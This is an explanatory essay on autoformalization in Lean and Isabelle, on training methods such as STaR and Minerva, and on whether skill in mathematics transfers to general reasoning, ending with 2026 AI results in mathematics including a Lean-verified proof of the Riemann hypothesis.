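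In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half of miniF2F's problems, although people had written the Lean statements. Some Lean versions were much easier than the original, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. Sixteen could not be proved, 13 of them in the test set, so Seed-Prover's score of 243 presumably comes from a version with repairs. When they corrected the statements, the test score of Goedel-V2, the strongest prover they tried, fell from 82.0% to 74.2%.

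They also gave the problems to an automatic translator and passed its output to the provers. With the best combination, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. Excluding proofs of theorems that were much too easy reduced this to 49.2%. With both the English and the Lean statements corrected, the figure was 69.7%.

Language models did not reliably catch bad translations. An automatic judge rated 97.5% of the test problems as correctly translated by one translator, Herald, while human experts accepted 62.7%. The experts accepted 88.1% of the first attempts by the best translator in the study. But its accuracy fell to 79.5% on the corrected problems, and Ospanov and colleagues suspect that it had seen some of the originals in training.

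By 2026, formalization had moved well beyond single competition problems. Language-model agents now do much of this work by writing files, running the proof assistant and revising their work in response to errors. Gauss, an agent from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the sphere-packing proofs that had won a Fields Medal, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). For dimension 8 it built on a plan people had prepared, but for dimension 24 it worked from the original paper.

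*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalized 39 sections of a standard topology textbook. ChatGPT 5.2 and then Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 85,472 lines of code in 24 working days, fully proving 806 results. These include Tychonoff's theorem (any product of compact spaces is compact), which Codex had failed even to state correctly in 2022.

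The procedure they settled on resembles the last two stages of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. The agent writes a skeleton with every step left unproved, Sledgehammer tries to fill the gaps, and the agent splits any step that is too hard. The agent chose its own definition of a topological space, which is incompatible with the one in Isabelle's library, so other users cannot simply combine the new theorems with the existing ones.

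People still have to check how the theorems are stated. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write definitions and proofs about how Isabelle displays types, then had a separate agent formalize them. They wrote no Isabelle code themselves. Before any formalization, a human reviewer noticed that one of the two main theorems in the first draft was trivially true as worded, and Isabelle would have accepted a proof of it.

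## Whether mathematics is a testbed for general reasoning

Mathematics can be a testbed for AI in two senses. In the weaker sense, it is convenient for studying how models behave, because the problems have little ambiguity and researchers can run every experiment on a computer. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, recommends it for these reasons, which hold even if skill in mathematics never transfers to anything else. Wu's aim of building machines that can reason depends on the stronger sense, in which a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at reasoning about other things.

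### The argument for transfer

Wu personally stated some of the premises, including mechanical checking, while others appear only in papers with co-authors. In Quanta Magazine's *To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches* (2023), Wu said that the internet is full of mathematics in ordinary language, but "essentially you can't do reinforcement learning with it". Reinforcement learning needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones, which prose does not provide. Proof assistants provide this signal but have little data. Wu wanted "some kind of bridge" between the two, and autoformalization was the candidate.

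Wu also told the magazine that the goal was a language model that would "understand what it's talking about". Wu and colleagues made a related claim in the autoformalization paper, writing that a successful system "would be a true testament to machine understanding" because it would have to grasp both the fuzziness of ordinary language and the precision of formal language. Codex fell well short of that standard in 2022. Wu attributed many of its failed translations to mathematical concepts that it could not understand, according to Eponymous Pickle's *AI Translates Math Problems into Code* (2022), which summarizes a New Scientist article. In the joint paper, Wu and colleagues also predicted a feedback loop in which better models would formalize more mathematics, which would in turn help train better models.

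Two more premises come from the synthetic experiments. INT holds that theorem proving requires generalization, since new theorems differ from those already proved. LIME assumes that a network can learn habits of reasoning separately from facts.

None of these premises implies that reasoning learned in mathematics transfers to other subjects. The argument for transfer appears in Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues' *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), in the chapter on reasoning, which lists Wu first of its eight authors. The chapter argues that many reasoning problems share a structure. A chemist planning how to make a drug can work back from the target molecule, reaction by reaction, to simpler chemicals, and a prover can work back from the goal to axioms. Both build a tree and must decide which branch to extend. A model trained on many subjects might learn once how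 to search such trees, and then need only the vocabulary of each new subject.

However, two problems can share a structure but be hard for different reasons. Deciding which reaction is likely to work takes knowledge of chemistry, and skill at choosing lemmas may not help. The chapter's other examples include writing programs and computer-aided design, and according to the chapter, such problems often come with a simulator that gives feedback along the way. Quanta Magazine went further, reporting that AI researchers in general, though not Wu specifically, think a machine that reasons well about mathematics should naturally acquire skills such as medical diagnosis. But a doctor works from incomplete evidence, may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and has nothing like a proof assistant's kernel to check it.

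### STaR: learning from an answer key

Wu's group also worked on reasoning without a proof assistant. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a language model on its own written-out reasoning, using only questions with known answers and a few worked examples. The method is a loop:

1. For each training question, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
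3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer as a hint. The program keeps the new reasoning if it ends in that answer, and removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts again at step 1.

The hints let the model learn from questions it cannot yet answer, which it could not do if it trained only on its successes. The loop is similar to expert iteration, but it checks answers against an answer key instead of checking proofs with a proof assistant's kernel.

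The group used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At first it could hardly add two-digit numbers, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without the working. When the group added longer numbers to the later rounds, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any in its training.

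The other tests used school word problems and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choices include a mouth, a fruit basket and a grocery cart.

| Version of GPT-J | Word problems | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt only | 3.1% | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 5.8% | 60.0% |
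| STaR without hints | 10.1% | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 10.7% | 72.5% |

On the commonsense questions, where people score 89%, STaR raised GPT-J's score to almost the 73.0% that GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, reached after fine-tuning on answers alone.

The commonsense result matters most here because it lies outside mathematics. It is good evidence that the training method works on more than one subject, but it is no evidence that skill transfers between subjects. The group trained a separate model for each task, so the commonsense model had no earlier training on sums or word problems.

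An answer key is also a much weaker check than a proof assistant's kernel. With five choices, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and simple word association raises this to about 30%. Some of the reasoning that passed the filter was therefore empty. Typically, it said only that the answer must have the property named in the question and that the chosen option has it. There was some sign that training improved the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and the crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation higher. But filtering out bad reasoning remained an open problem, and it is harder with yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right.

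### Minerva: right answers from wrong reasoning

Minerva tested how much further training on mathematical text could improve a language model's mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued training Google's general-purpose model PaLM on web pages and research papers that contained mathematics. They kept the formulas intact in this dataset of 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

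Wu and his colleagues tested Minerva on MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had solved 8.8% of them. The Minerva model built from it solved 33.6% with one attempt at each problem, and 50.3% when it wrote 64 solutions to each and gave the most common final answer. Wu gives the score as 51% on his homepage, and adds that it "was predicted to happen in 2025", three years after Minerva achieved it.

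The model does not seem to have memorized the problems. When the researchers changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems it had solved, its accuracy did not clearly fall. It also improved on PaLM outside pure mathematics. On 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses, including solid-state chemistry and special relativity, it scored 17.6%, or 30.8% with voting, compared with PaLM's 7.1%. This improvement may not be transfer from mathematics. The model could have learned the science directly, since many of the research papers in its training data may have been about science.

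All these scores measure only whether the final answer is right. To see how often right answers came from bad reasoning, the researchers took 100 MATH problems, 20 at each of five levels of difficulty, and read the solutions in which a smaller Minerva model had reached the right answer. The reasoning was faulty or incomplete in fewer than 5% of these solutions on the easiest problems and in 30% on the hardest. The average, weighted by how often the model was right at each level, was 8%. The estimates for each level are rough, since each rests on at most 20 solutions, but they suggest that answer-checking becomes less reliable as problems get harder. A training loop like STaR's would keep those faulty solutions as good examples.

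For a related reason, Szegedy doubted that Minerva's approach would work on complicated problems. Minerva had no automatic way to check its work, so people had to point out its mistakes. Quanta Magazine suggested that this might limit how good it could get.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

A direct way to test transfer is to train a model on mathematics alone and then measure its performance on other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by two methods. One was imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, filtered to those with correct answers. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own solutions and received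 a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
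| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all these scores, though by less than three points on the medical questions. Imitation made the model almost as good at mathematics but worse at four of the six other tests. Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over better than those trained by imitation.

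The largest gain in the table is in planning, but it is probably the least informative. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, averaged only 32.3 in mathematics yet scored 69.3 in planning. Since the gain hardly depends on how much mathematics the model learned, it is unlikely to come from mathematical skill. Perhaps the original model had trouble with the format of the test. On the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and medicine), the average rose from 36.6 to 37.5 with imitation and to 46.2 with reinforcement learning.

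The same test distorts the study's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies the result by 100. On reasoning tests outside mathematics, the copy that imitated shorter solutions has an index of 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. The imitating copy's index is so high because it gained little in mathematics while its planning score rose more than sixfold from a very low start, so the raw scores are a better guide.

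Reinforcement learning may have done better than imitation because it changed the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the model's internal activity. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation, which fits this explanation. But on tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, although the average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. The size of the shift evidently doesn't fully explain the difference in performance.

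The experiment also does not isolate imitation as the cause, because the two methods differed both in how the model learned and in whose solutions it learned from. In STaR, the model imitates its own solutions. Testing a copy trained that way would help show whether the damage comes from imitation itself or from copying another model.

Other evidence is mixed. In the 2026 experiments on procedural pre-training, training on abstract strings helped models learn ordinary language and code, so practice with symbols can be useful well outside mathematics. But the Lean provers in Ineq-Comp had trouble transferring a skill even from one kind of inequality to another. Much of the transfer in Wu's own field also goes the other way, from general training to mathematics. Codex could write Isabelle even though Isabelle made up at most a tiny part of its training data, and GPT-f proved more theorems after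 pre-training on web text.

Some researchers at OpenAI expect progress in mathematics to extend to other sciences. Sébastien Bubeck told The Decoder that this should happen because the company's training methods are not specific to mathematics. STaR supports this to some extent, since the same training loop worked on arithmetic and on commonsense questions. But such methods need a way to tell good results from bad ones. In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed why real-world tasks do not fit into reinforcement learning environments. They also said that verifying a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics can take a century. A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof in the meantime, but it cannot check whether a new concept was worth introducing.

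### The automated mathematician in 2026

Progress towards an automated mathematician has been much faster than the evidence for transfer might suggest. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but notes that olympiad problems, unlike research problems, have known answers. A year later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to settle the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when a system of polynomials can be inverted.

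On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. Alpöge described steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

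The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Nobody could have read that much code in a day, so the certification depended on mechanical checking. A version posted five days after the first had 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

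In June 2024, the journalist Christoph Drösser said Wu and Szegedy had predicted that mathematics would be "solved" in two to three years, according to Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* (2025). Whether it has now been solved depends on what counts as mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote "We still haven't solved math" after one of the company's announcements, because its model Astra was not creating new branches of the subject. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check that the proof is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

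The Riemann hypothesis proof shows that a language model working with a mathematician and a proof assistant can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but not that learning mathematics made the model better at anything else. Claude is a general-purpose model trained on far more than mathematics, so if it also reasons well about contracts or symptoms, it may have learned this from legal and medical texts. Its general abilities may also have made it good at mathematics, rather than the reverse.

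To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare copies of a model that differ only in what they were trained on. Huan and colleagues came close with their 14-billion-parameter model, but all its training problems were mathematical. A copy trained in the same way on programming, where a computer can also check the results, would show whether mathematics is a particularly good place to start.
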